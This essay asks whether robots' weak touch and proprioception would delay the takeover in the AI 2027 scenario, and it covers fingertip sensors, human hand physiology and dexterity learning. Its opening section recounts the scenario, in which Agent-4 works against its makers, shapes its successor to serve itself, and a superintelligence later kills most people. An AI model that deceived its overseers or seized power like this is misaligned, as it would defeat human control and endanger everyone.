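# Would limited robot touch and proprioception delay AI takeover scenarios such as AI 2027?

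## What AI 2027 says about robots, and where sensing comes in

*AI 2027*, published online by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is a scenario of how artificial intelligence could outgrow human control within about five years. It starts with the AI products of mid-2025, moves forward a month or so at a time, and splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) builds an industrial economy out of robots and then kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, a small committee of people keeps control. Millions of people, including US Vice President Vance, have read the scenario, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

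Robots matter in AI 2027 because a superintelligence in a data centre needs something with hands to pour concrete or wire a switchboard. Today's robot hands feel little of what they hold, often sense the state of their own fingers poorly, and depend mostly on cameras. If that is a serious handicap, it might delay a takeover of this kind, and the question is by how much.

Forecasters and AI policy people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and wrote a shorter scenario in 2021 that anticipated, among other things, US export controls on AI chips. Eli Lifland is a top competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. It lists experts in AI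 governance and technical AI among the commenters but does not mention roboticists.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes the scenario on its web version as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 it added a note to prevent a common misreading. At publication, 2027 was the group's modal year for artificial general intelligence, meaning the single most likely year, but its members' medians were "somewhat longer". A year can be the most likely one even when more than half of the total probability lies after it. The group considers everything past 2026 much less grounded than the earlier part, and thinks the growth in AI ability during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. A "delay" here therefore means a delay to this one scenario. Evidence that the robots would come two years late would not change most of the group's wider forecast.

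### Who does the physical work

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models take over more and more of the company's own research. By March 2027 its Agent-3 outdoes the best human programmers. By September Agent-4 outdoes the best human AI researchers, and has started working against its makers. An oversight committee hears the evidence in October and votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. From there the race ending runs like this:

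| Date | What happens | Who does the physical work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | People, in the ordinary economy |
| 2028 | The US and China open special economic zones | People, on Agent-5's instructions |
| End of 2028 | The zones turn out a million new robots a month | People and robots |
| Late 2029 | The zones overflow and new ones open around the world | Mostly robots; people keep a few niche trades |
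| Early 2030 | The robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean | Robots |
| Mid-2030 | The AI releases biological weapons; drones hunt down survivors | Drones and robots |

AI 2027 places the loss of human control before any of the new robots exist (first row). In the scenario, December 2027 was "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of steering events. What a takeover strictly needs from robots is therefore a separate question.

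In AI 2027's special economic zones, the government waives the usual red tape and the AI acts as central planner. Many workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for very high pay. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to tell them every detail of how to build a factory. This AI-directed human labour combines machine planning with human hands, which have a full sense of touch.

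Most of the detail on how this works is in the slowdown ending, where similar zones open in 2028. There the AI joins a video call on each worker's phone and tells the worker which piece to install where, while staying on calls with every supplier. Car plants supply the first robots. The US builds about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that buying and converting a tenth of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts on this in February 2028, and production is projected to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. The race ending reaches that rate at the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues' precedent is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks, and they imagine this conversion going about five times faster.

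The new robots then help build better factories, which build more and better robots. The authors use "robot economy" to mean a set of factories, machines and robots that together produce more of themselves, and they guess that the one in their scenario would double in about a year or less.

AI 2027's figure of a million robots a month covers humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. A footnote adds that many of the new "robots" do not move around and are really machine tools, such as an extremely precise metal 3D printer or new equipment for factories and laboratories. Fewer than a million robots a month would therefore have hands, but AI 2027 does not estimate how many.

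### What the text contains about hands

Robots take over a lot of manual work in AI 2027, but the scenario never mentions tactile sensing or proprioception (a body's sense of its own position). Neither do its footnotes or its 23 appendices.

AI 2027 mentions dexterity, the ability to grasp, reorient and use varied objects with the hands, in only one sentence, which is in the slowdown ending. It says that in May 2028 the new robots "match or exceed human dexterity for most movement types". In the same month, a robot passes the Coffee Test, proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires it to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The race ending has no matching sentence, but its AI is at least as capable by then, so it seems fair to assume the same robots exist there.

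May 2028 is three months after the design work on those robots begins. AI 2027 does not explain how the robots acquire their dexterity, beyond "decades of design progress" by the AIs. The closest it comes is a footnote saying that robots still need real-world experience, but much less than human roboticists would need, because the AIs have built excellent simulations and good methods for transferring skills from simulation to real machines. By 2027, companies such as Tesla have also produced large fleets of robots, which supply data. According to a second footnote, large AIs in data centres control the robots over the internet, while smaller AIs on board can manage most simple jobs if the connection drops. Presumably the onboard AI would also have to handle the quickest reactions, such as tightening the grip on a slipping tool.

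In its race ending, AI 2027 comes closest to the sensing objection when it says that in mid-2028 Agent-5 has had only a few months of practice in most professions, and that for a short while some people are still better at niche skills. It doesn't name those skills, but manual ones would be an obvious candidate.

AI 2027 may treat touch as one of the hundreds of engineering problems that a superintelligence would solve, or it may not consider touch at all. The scenario has the same weak point either way. Thinking can go a hundred times faster, but AI 2027 itself says that "the bottleneck is physical", and that machines take time to buy, assemble and ship. If robots lack touch because nobody has found the right design, a superintelligence might fix that in weeks. If they lack it because the skill takes enormous amounts of practice with real objects, or because somebody has to manufacture millions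 of fingertip sensors that survive factory work, the fix will take calendar time however intelligent the AI is.

### How the forecast has fared

A July 2025 revision to AI 2027's timelines moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantitative predictions was roughly 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the averaging method, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

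The estimates then reversed and moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) The main reason was that they now estimated that the length of coding tasks AI can handle doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. In August the project added evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up coding. Its next update, dated 10 November 2026, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is the stage at which AI doing AI research produces better AI, which speeds up the research further.

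In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander also credits *AI 2027* with foreseeing the sudden rise of coding agents in early 2026. His post introduces its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040 instead of letting it arrive in 2030. Even on this slower path, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It is hard to see how that could happen unless machines had also taken over most manual jobs, so the sequel keeps *AI 2027*'s assumption about robots.

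So the software part of the scenario is running months to a couple of years late, or perhaps hardly late at all on the authors' latest view. The robot part has had no comparable test. The chapters for 2025 contain no forecasts about robots, and the spring and summer updates were based on evidence about code, computing power and revenue, not on whether robots can do tasks such as connecting a cable.

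### One plug, four kinds of sensing

One small factory job is pushing a plug into a socket on the back of a cabinet, where the hand hides both from view. Most people can do this while holding a conversation. A robot can use up to four sources of information to do it.

Cameras can find the cabinet, and perhaps the socket, from a distance and guide the hand to the right area. For the last centimetre, the robot's own hand blocks their view. A camera on the wrist sometimes helps, if the fingers and the plug don't block its view too.

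Proprioception is a body's sense of its own joint positions, movements and forces. In a robot it comes from encoders, which measure how far each joint has turned, and from motor currents and torque sensors, which indicate how hard each joint is working. A computer works out where the hand is from the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's segments. Small errors in the angles grow with distance along the arm. If the shoulder encoder is off by a tenth of a degree, the hand at the end of a one-metre arm is off by about 1.7 millimetres, which can be enough for a plug it is holding to miss a socket. Even perfect proprioception would not give the plug's position in the hand.

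Force/torque sensing measures push and twist at a joint, wrist or finger. A wrist sensor typically gives six numbers, three for the push and three for the twist. When the plug hits the metal plate instead of the hole, the push rises and the robot can stop before it breaks something. If the plug touches the plate at a single point, the twist is τ = r × F, where F is the push and r is the contact's position relative to the sensor. The robot can use this to narrow the contact down to a line in space, and knowing the plug's shape can narrow it to a point on that line. If the plug touches in two places, the sensor measures only the combined push and twist.

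Tactile sensing, or touch, measures the location, force and direction of contact at the skin or fingertip, and whether the object is slipping. Suppose the plug catches on the rim of the socket and swivels a little between finger and thumb. Proprioception doesn't register this because the finger joints have barely moved, and the cameras can't see it. The wrist sensor picks up a change in force, but that change could have several causes. If the fingertip can sense the plug rolling across its surface, the robot can detect that the plug is now crooked.

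But engineers can work around a robot's lack of touch in several ways. The robot can slide the plug in a small spiral until the resistance drops. Engineers can give the robot a springy wrist or a gripper moulded to the plug so that the plug cannot swivel, or give the socket a funnel-shaped mouth. A jig can hold the cabinet in the same place every time. They can also put a camera behind the cabinet, redesign the product so that it needs no plug there, or have a person push the plug in.

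Poor sensing would delay the *AI 2027* scenario only if three things are true. Robots' sensors must be poor compared with both a human hand and what the work requires. Those sensors must limit what robots can do even after cameras, force sensing, practice and well-designed fixtures have compensated as far as they can. And the scenario must depend on robots doing the tasks that remain out of reach. Even if all three hold, poor sensing would only delay the scenario, and the length of the delay would depend on how fast human or AI engineers closed the gap.

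In AI 2027, people are available to push in the plugs through much of 2028, while an AI watches through a camera and tells them which one. Many of the robots they build don't need hands. Clumsy robots would start to cause delays once the zones ran short of workers, or once the AI wanted to do without them. In the race ending, this would happen sometime between the end of 2028 and early 2030.

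## What human hands sense and what robot hands sense

The usual standard for a robot hand is the human hand, and physiologists have measured in some detail what it can feel. Since the 1970s, Roland Johansson of Umeå University in Sweden has recorded signals from single nerve fibres in awake volunteers. An experimenter pushes a needle electrode through the skin of the arm into a nerve, finds the signal of one touch fibre, and presses, stretches or vibrates the hand to see what makes it fire.

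Johansson and his colleague Åke Vallbo used such recordings to estimate in 1979 that about 17,000 touch fibres serve the hairless skin of one hand. Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, still treat this count as the gold standard. People often quote it as 17,000 "receptors", which is too low because most fibres branch near their ends. Corniani and Saal estimate that the most common type of fibre alone connects to more than 155,000 tiny sensing organs. The fibre count is more useful for a comparison with robots because each fibre is a separate line that carries signals out of the hand.

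The fibres come in four types. Fast-adapting fibres fire only while the skin is moving or changing shape, and slowly adapting ones keep firing under a steady push or stretch.

| Fibre type | Share of the 17,000 | Fibres per square centimetre | What makes it fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-adapting I | 43% | 141 at the fingertip, 25 in the palm | Skin changing shape, including the first small slips |
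| Slowly adapting I | 25% | 70 at the fingertip, 10 in the palm | Steady pressure, edges |
| Slowly adapting II | 19% | About 12 throughout | Skin stretching sideways |
| Fast-adapting II | Up to 13% | About 25 at the finger ends, 10 elsewhere | Vibration of roughly 40 to 400 Hz, such as a held tool striking something |

At the fingertip, the sensitive spots of neighbouring nerve fibres of the two densest types are about a millimetre apart, according to *Skin and Mechanoreceptor Contribution to Tactile Input for Perception*. People can feel finer detail than this spacing suggests because the spots overlap and the brain compares many fibres at once. In one experiment, people handling an object could sense the direction of an edge to within 3 degrees.

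Corniani and Saal also estimate that people lose 5 to 8% of their touch fibres with every decade of adult life. An electrician would have about 14 to 22% fewer at 60 than at 30, yet most electricians of that age can still wire a switchboard. Experience presumably makes up for some of the loss, but their ability to keep working suggests that many jobs don't need all the touch fibres a young adult has.

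### How touch controls grip

A held object slips when the pull along the skin exceeds the friction. To prevent this, each finger has to press with a force G of at least L/μ, where L is the load that finger carries and μ is the coefficient of static friction between skin and object. A 300-gram tool held between thumb and index finger weighs 2.9 newtons, so each digit carries about 1.5 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each has to press with at least 2.9 newtons.

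*Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* (Zangrandi, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2021), a review of grip experiments, reports that people typically press 10 to 40% harder than the minimum needed to hold an object. For the tool, that is 3.2 to 4.1 newtons. A weaker grip risks dropping it, and a much stronger one tires the hand and would crush something fragile. When an anaesthetic numbs the fingers, people squeeze much harder than they need to.

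When an object begins to slip, the skin at the edge of the contact patch slides first while the centre still sticks. The stuck area then shrinks until the whole patch is moving. Fast-adapting type I nerve fibres fire during this partial slip, early enough for the hand to tighten its grip before the object gets away. According to Zangrandi and colleagues, the first muscle response to a sudden extra load comes through the spinal cord after 25 to 50 milliseconds. A second response, partly through the brain, comes after 50 to 70 milliseconds, and a deliberate response takes more than 100.

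For *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation* (2021), Delhaye, Jarocka and colleagues slid a transparent plate against volunteers' fingertips, filming the skin through the plate while recording from single nerve fibres. All the fibres responded to slip.

A robot may not need thousands of channels to do something similar. In *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage*, Willemet, Huloux and Wiertlewski (2022) measured how fingertip skin deforms just before it slides. A handful of typical patterns accounted for most of the deformation, and a computer program could use them to predict whether the object was about to slip, whatever the friction.

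People don't always use the information they have, either. Willemet, Roël and colleagues (2024), in *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, built an object whose glass sides become more slippery within 20 milliseconds when they vibrate at an ultrasonic frequency people can't feel. Twenty volunteers held it while watching a nature documentary. They tightened their grip when the friction dropped but did not loosen it when the friction rose. While lifting the object, only 12 of the 20 matched their grip to how slippery it was. The other eight always squeezed hard enough for either surface, averaging 3.4 newtons instead of 2.6. A robot without touch can also grip sturdy objects hard enough to hold them whether or not they are slippery.

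These reactions are also too slow to control a whole movement. The hand takes about a tenth of a second to correct its grip after the fingertips feel something unexpected. The brain therefore sets the force in advance, based on how the object looks and how heavy it was last time, and uses touch to check the result. Someone who picks up a nearly empty milk carton expecting a full one lifts too hard before the correction arrives. Electronic control loops can run much faster. A robot with good predictions and quick motors might therefore need less touch sensing than a person, though it would still need to detect wrong predictions.

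### Hands without feeling

Two well-known videos from Johansson's laboratory show what touch contributes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses them in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* as evidence for the claim in his title. In the first video, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She goes back to the box, straightens the matches, gets hold of one, and fumbles as she tries to turn it the right way round. She eventually lights it, after about four times as long.

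Only her fingertips were numb. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense her joints and the forces in her muscles, so in some ways she was better off than most robots. But the videos show only one person, who presumably had little practice with numb fingers. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) cites a larger test in which seven out of ten people dropped an object when an anaesthetic had numbed their finger pads, though normally none of them would.

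People who lose touch for good have years to adapt. The most famous is Ian Waterman, called IW in scientific papers. When he was 19, a viral infection led to the loss of the large nerve fibres that carry touch and proprioception from below his neck. His motor nerves still work, and he still feels pain and temperature. At first he could not make any controlled movement. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* describes how he taught himself to move again over several years by watching his limbs and thinking through each action. He still has to concentrate on everything he does, even sitting. According to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, a head cold forces him to go to bed because he can't move when he can't think.

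Miall and colleagues asked Waterman and two women with similar losses, GL and WL, to reach for 20 objects, from a marble and a pencil to a cylinder 12 centimetres wide, and lift each one five times. They could do it, but they opened their hands wider than other people as they reached, and had the most trouble with the smallest objects. They usually avoided the pinch between thumb and index finger that others use for small objects. When GL tried it on a tube 1.5 centimetres wide, the tube slipped, and she clamped it between her thumb and the side of her finger instead. Waterman got the pencil off the table by pressing on its tip with his other hand to tilt the shaft up.

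Such tricks seem to make a large difference. On a list of 18 everyday manual activities, Waterman rated only two as difficult, though he said most would be difficult or impossible "the normal way". GL and WL both rated the eight hardest as difficult or impossible. The three have different losses, so technique may not explain the whole gap.

The task closest to pushing a plug into a socket is the grooved pegboard, whose ridged pegs fit their holes only when turned the right way. Miall and colleagues report that one patient with a severe loss of touch and proprioception took about 14 minutes to do it, ten times as long as usual. If robots were that slow, a factory would need ten of them to match one person working the same hours, or three or four if the robots ran around the clock and the person worked eight hours a day.

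Waterman had 19 years of normal sensation before his illness, and some of his skill may depend on what he learned then. *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control* (Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares him with KS, a woman born without touch or proprioception. She writes and draws with the pen in her fist, and appears to make some movements without consciously supervising them, which Waterman can hardly do. As she has never felt anything with her hands, she must have learned to use them mostly by sight. Missing sensation occasionally helps. In an earlier experiment, Waterman traced smooth shapes in a mirror faster than other people, probably because he couldn't feel a hand position that contradicted what he saw.

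In an older, less encouraging case, a man known as GO could tap his fingers, draw shapes in the air and press with a requested force in the laboratory by watching his hands. After about half a minute without looking, he could no longer do these simple tasks. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* quotes the original 1982 study, which described his hands as "relatively useless to him in daily life". Robot demonstrations can be similarly misleading if the tasks are short and well lit, with nothing blocking the robot's view.

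In all these cases, people who lost touch could still do a good deal with their hands as long as they could see them, though more slowly and less reliably. It is unclear how far this applies to robots. These people have human brains and soft, slightly sticky fingertips, which most robots lack. But most of them also lost proprioception, which robots have. The constant attention that exhausts Waterman would also be less of a problem for a computer, which can monitor a camera image all day.

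### What robot fingertips measure

Most touch sensors on robot hands use one of three designs. In a gel camera, a small camera inside the fingertip films the back of a soft, illuminated gel. An object pressing on the gel changes the picture, and software works out the shape of the contact. Dots in the gel shift when something pulls it sideways. A pressure array is a thin sheet of conductive plastic whose electrical resistance falls under pressure, with a grid of electrodes that measure the resistance at each point. A magnetic skin is a layer of soft rubber containing magnets or magnetic particles. Chips beneath it measure how the magnetic field changes when the rubber moves.

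None of these designs matches human skin on resolution, speed and force at once, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey from November. The table takes its figures for gel cameras and pressure arrays from that survey. Its descriptions of magnetic skins come from *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), *Tactile Robotics* (2025) and *TacO* (2026), which compares sensors on robot grippers.

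| | Human fingertip | Gel camera | Pressure array | Magnetic skin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spacing or resolution | About 1 mm between fibres | Tens to hundreds of micrometres | Millimetres | Coarser than a gel camera or a dense pressure array |
| Speed | Vibration up to about 400 Hz | 30 to 60 pictures a second | Usually tens of readings a second | Can be faster than a camera |
| Sideways force | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
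| Durability | Heals, but loses fibres with age | Gel wears out | Readings drift with use | Can be good |
| Other drawbacks | | Bulky | Readings lag behind the force | Other magnets interfere |
| Relative cost | | Falling as cameras get cheaper | Low | Moderate |

Gel cameras do best on resolution. *DigiTac* (2022) reports that the DIGIT, a gel camera about 2 centimetres wide, can show the faint texture of a 3D-printed surface just by pressing on it. A person who rests a fingertip on the same surface can't feel the texture.

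People normally slide a finger across a texture, which turns it into vibration. A gel camera taking 60 pictures a second cannot capture vibrations above 30 Hz, because a sensor needs at least two readings per cycle. Fast-adapting type II fibres respond to roughly 40 to 400 Hz. The camera can therefore miss the brief buzz when a screwdriver drops into a slot or a connector clicks into place.

Slip is easier for it to handle. A new picture arrives every 17 to 33 milliseconds, and a person's reflexes take up to 70 milliseconds. If the software and motors can respond in the remaining 40 milliseconds or so, the robot can tighten its grip about as quickly as a person.

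Touch sensors can be faster than the table suggests. *Tactile Robotics* mentions NUskin, a pressure-sensing skin that takes 4,000 readings a second, about a hundred times as many as the table gives for its type, and *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) lists quick response among the strengths of pressure arrays. Slow readings seem to be typical of cheap arrays. Engineers can also put several kinds of sensor in one finger. *TacO* includes a contact microphone, a cheap disc under the fingertip surface that picks up vibration, and *HumanFT* (2024) describes a fingertip that combines a camera, force measurement, a vibration sensor and an overheating alarm. Combining sensors can fill most of the gaps in the table at one fingertip, but it makes the fingertip more expensive and adds parts that can break.

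### What humanoid hands carry

Most robot hands with touch sensors have them only at the fingertips. A few research hands can feel contact over much more of their surface. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), another survey from November, reports that the F-TAC Hand measures contact at a resolution of 0.1 millimetres over 70% of its surface. It also describes an Allegro Hand, a common research model, with magnetic sensors on the fingertips, finger segments and palm.

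*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that pressure arrays are the most common touch sensors in the hands of mass-produced humanoids, because they are cheap. These arrays measure how hard an object presses into the skin, but not how hard it pulls along the surface. If a plug swivels between finger and thumb, the pattern of pressure moves by a point or two on the sensor grid, and the robot may not register it. If a smooth cable starts to slide lengthwise, the pattern may hardly change at all.

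Even so, this is probably an improvement on a few years ago. Khamis (2023), in *Evolving humanoid robotic dexterity from toddler to adult*, wrote that most robots had only a force/torque sensor at the wrist, and sometimes a pressure film on the fingers. She co-founded Contactile, which sells touch sensors, so she had a commercial interest in describing other robots' touch sensing as inadequate, but her description fits what others reported at the time.

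Researchers often train robots to use touch with better sensors than production models have. *Learning Physical Interaction* counts 15 methods that use gel cameras, seven of which use sensors from the GelSight family. Some of these sensors are already built into a complete hand, the SharpaWave. A skill learned from detailed gel images won't necessarily work on a hand with a coarse pressure film, so factory robots may be further behind laboratory robots than published results suggest.

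Price is one reason for the gap. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) reports that humanoids sold for average prices as high as $200,000 in 2024, and it lists dexterous hands and force sensors among the costly parts. A manufacturer trying to lower the price has good reason to choose the cheapest useful tactile skin.

Wear is another problem. Cottrell and Tippur (2026), in *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation*, describe the gel cameras now on sale as vulnerable to scraping and to repeated hard presses on one spot. They covered a gel with a thin, tough plastic film and put the sensing parts in a cartridge that swaps out quickly. A machine pushed a probe into nine of these fingertips 45 times a minute with 39 newtons, the weight of 4 kilograms. All nine still worked when the experiment stopped, after five days for seven of them and six and eight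 days for the other two. In this test and a second one with sandpaper, Cottrell and Tippur found the new design more than a hundred times as durable.

Five days at that rate is 324,000 presses. A robot that gripped something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day would make 7,200 grips a day and reach the same number in 45 days. Few of its grips would be as hard as the probe's presses, but a real factory would also expose the fingertips to oil, heat and metal shavings. Gel fingertips could plausibly become parts that, like tyres or drill bits, a factory has to keep in stock because they wear out, in this case within weeks or months.

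### Where the arm and fingers are

Robots, however, have better proprioception than humans, at least in their arms. People are imprecise about where their unseen fingers are. *Dynamic thumb localization and its adaptation* reports an experiment in which a machine moved people's hidden thumbs, and they misjudged the position by about 25 degrees, or 1.1 centimetres. An earlier experiment with stationary fingers found an average error of 3.7 centimetres per digit.

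People are better at comparing two positions than at locating a finger in space. *Finger Posture and Finger Load are Perceived Independently* found that people can distinguish knuckle angles about 5 degrees apart, while earlier studies put the threshold at 1 to 2 degrees. For the wrist, *Robot-Aided Assessment of Wrist Proprioception* reports thresholds of 2.2 degrees for up-and-down bending and 1.5 degrees for side-to-side bending. In the studies collected in *Quantification of upper limb position sense using an exoskeleton*, people who had to match or identify the position of an elbow or wrist were typically off by 2 to 6 degrees.

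An encoder with 14 bits divides a full turn into 16,384 steps of 0.022 degrees each. Imperfect mounting and flexing gears make the real error larger, so suppose it is 0.1 degrees, as in the plug example, with the shoulder joint 0.7 metres from the fingertip. For small angles, the fingertip moves by the distance times the angle in radians:

700 mm × 0.1 × π/180 ≈ 1.2 mm

An error of 1 degree at the shoulder would put the fingertip off by 12 millimetres, and an error of 2 degrees, as in a fairly good human joint, would put it off by 24. Errors at the other joints add to this. If the shoulder, elbow and wrist are all off by 0.1 degrees in the same direction, with the elbow 0.4 metres from the fingertip and the wrist 0.18, the total error is 2.2 millimetres.

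A rigid robot arm can sense its own position ten or more times as finely as a person can. People can still push in a plug because they get the hand roughly into place, feel the plug touch the rim, and correct from there. Khamis similarly describes the human body as an imprecise machine that can do very precise tasks because it has so many sensors. Robot designers have traditionally relied on precise joints instead, which works well as long as everything else is exactly where it should be.

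Joint position is harder to sense in robot fingers than in robot arms. A human-sized finger has little room for motors, so many designs put them in the forearm or palm and pull on the finger joints through cables, much as human muscles pull on tendons. The encoder is often on the motor, where it measures how much cable the motor has wound in. That measurement gives the finger's angle only if the cable doesn't stretch.

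Cables stretch under load. If a cable runs over a pulley with a radius of 8 millimetres at the knuckle and lengthens by half a millimetre, the knuckle is off by 0.5/8 radians, or 3.6 degrees, and a fingertip 80 millimetres away is off by 5 millimetres. The software can't correct this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the stretch depends on how hard the finger is pushing and changes as the cable ages. Backlash, the slack in a gear or cable, adds another error each time the motor reverses, because the motor turns slightly before the finger moves.

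Friction also makes the force measurement less accurate. Where a cable slides around a bend, the tension on the far side is the near-side tension times e^(−μφ), where μ is the coefficient of friction and φ is the angle of the bend in radians. For μ = 0.1, friction takes away 15% of the force at a single right-angle bend, and 47% if the bends along the route add up to a full turn. Friction acts in the opposite direction when the finger is being pushed back instead of pulling, so the same motor current can correspond to quite different forces at the fingertip.

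A robot hand like this senses its joint angles not much better than a person does, and it lacks the skin dense with nerve endings that makes up for this in people. Human skin also helps with proprioception, because the skin on the back of the hand stretches as the fingers bend, and nerve fibres there signal the joint angle about as sensitively as those in the muscles. Engineers can fix most of the problem by putting an encoder in every finger joint, and some hands have them, but each encoder takes up space and needs wires that run past the other joints.

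### Sensitivity, wear and wiring

The wiring problem grows with the area of skin. A hand with 1,000 touch points would need more than 1,000 wires if each point had its own. In a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, 64 wires are enough to read 1,024 points one after another. Reading each point 1,000 times a second takes about a million measurements a second, which electronics can handle without much difficulty. Keeping the wires intact is harder, because they have to pass through knuckles that bend thousands of times in a shift, and one broken row wire disables 32 points. Chips inside each finger segment can reduce the number of wires to a few, but the chips have to fit in the finger and keep working there.

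Robot hands therefore lack sensors on the palm and along the fingers mainly because of cost, wiring and wear. The F-TAC Hand shows that sensors with high enough resolution exist, and coarse ones would be enough for much of the hand. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* suggests that wide, coarse coverage is plausibly enough for holding and turning an object, while detecting slip, sensing texture and fitting parts together with sub-millimetre precision require high resolution at the point of contact.

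Mass-produced humanoids get less information from their fingertips than people do. A sensor that doesn't measure sideways force and takes only a few dozen readings a second can't supply the information a person uses to catch a slipping object or feel a connector click. Software can only partly reconstruct that information from motor currents and cameras. Cable-driven fingers also have poor joint sense. Both problems have known remedies, but neither remedy is yet standard on a cheap hand that has to last for months. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* and the other surveys describe no skin that combines human-like speed, fine resolution and sideways force sensing over a whole hand, let alone one that a factory could make by the million.

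Much of the remaining work on robot touch is integrating sensors and making them durable, and there is less need for a new way of sensing. This matters for AI 2027 because even a well-designed fingertip has to be tested to find out how long it lasts. Cottrell and Tippur's accelerated test took five to eight days to simulate perhaps a month or two of use. Several rounds of such tests would fit into the months that the scenario allows for robot design, but a fault that takes a year to appear would not show up until the robots were already at work.

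## The argument that robots cannot learn dexterity without touch data

A better fingertip sensor helps only if software can turn its readings into movements, and most robot software now learns to do this from examples. Brooks argues in his September 2025 essay that robot companies are collecting the wrong kind of examples.

Brooks mainly criticizes Tesla and Figure, two American companies that build humanoid robots. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up. Figure had announced that it would teach its robots from first-person video of people. By Brooks's account, neither company planned to record what the hands felt. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of them to factories. His current company makes warehouse robots on wheels and competes with humanoid makers for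 investors' money.

### Brooks's argument

Brooks starts with three successes of machine learning: turning speech into text, labelling images, and producing fluent language. People often call these "end-to-end" learning, meaning that raw data goes in, answers come out, and nobody designs the steps between. Brooks thinks the term is misleading, because in all three cases engineers had already built a front end that puts the signal into a useful form.

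Speech software typically samples sound about 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into slices of about 25 milliseconds, and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this method comes from telephone engineers, who wanted to fit more calls on a wire and had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image software puts the camera's stream of numbers back into a grid. A convolutional network then looks for the same small patterns everywhere in the grid, so it can recognise a cat in any part of the picture. Its inventor took the idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models cut English text into tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word pieces, and turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects how people use it.

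There is no similar tradition of recording touch. People can record a voice and play it to someone on another continent, but they can't do the same with the feeling of tightening a screw. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch, so Brooks concludes that video leaves out much of what a robot would need to learn.

The telephone engineers also had an easy test. If a listener could still understand a compressed voice, the signal contained everything necessary. Nobody can yet properly test touch by replaying a recording on someone's fingertips and seeing whether they can do the job, so researchers have to guess which parts of touch are worth recording.

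### Does touch need a front end?

Brooks's image example is somewhat out of date. Many vision models are now transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and learn from data how the squares relate to each other. Engineers still supply the grid, but they build in much less structure than a convolutional network has. *EgoTac* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to estimate touch from video. A ready-made front end for touch is therefore not essential, though a network that has to learn more of the structure generally needs more data.

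Engineers have also started to build front ends for touch. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a robot with two 22-joint hands. It compresses the last 16 force readings from each finger into a few tokens, and adds the newest reading and a map of how the fingertip has deformed. When the team fed force readings directly into an existing robot model, its average success rate fell from 17% to 6%. This drop supports Brooks's view that touch data needs careful preparation, but the new front end also suggests a single research team can make a useful start on it.

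A reader of the essay also objected that enough video might be enough for dexterity, since language models mastered language from text alone. Sceptics had thought that was impossible because words refer to things a machine has never experienced, but Brooks himself acknowledges that the models did it. I'm wary of this comparison because a language model is trained on text and has to produce text, while a robot has to produce forces as well as movements, and video records only the movements.

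### What cameras can recover

Some forces have visible effects, such as a sponge flattening, a fingertip turning pale, or a box starting to slide. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to estimate force from images, using 5.7 million pairs of images and touch labels that came partly from people wearing gloves with 264 force sensors. In familiar settings, its estimates at the points of contact were off by less than 0.06 newtons on average, about the weight of 6 grams. They tracked changes in the real force only moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.5.

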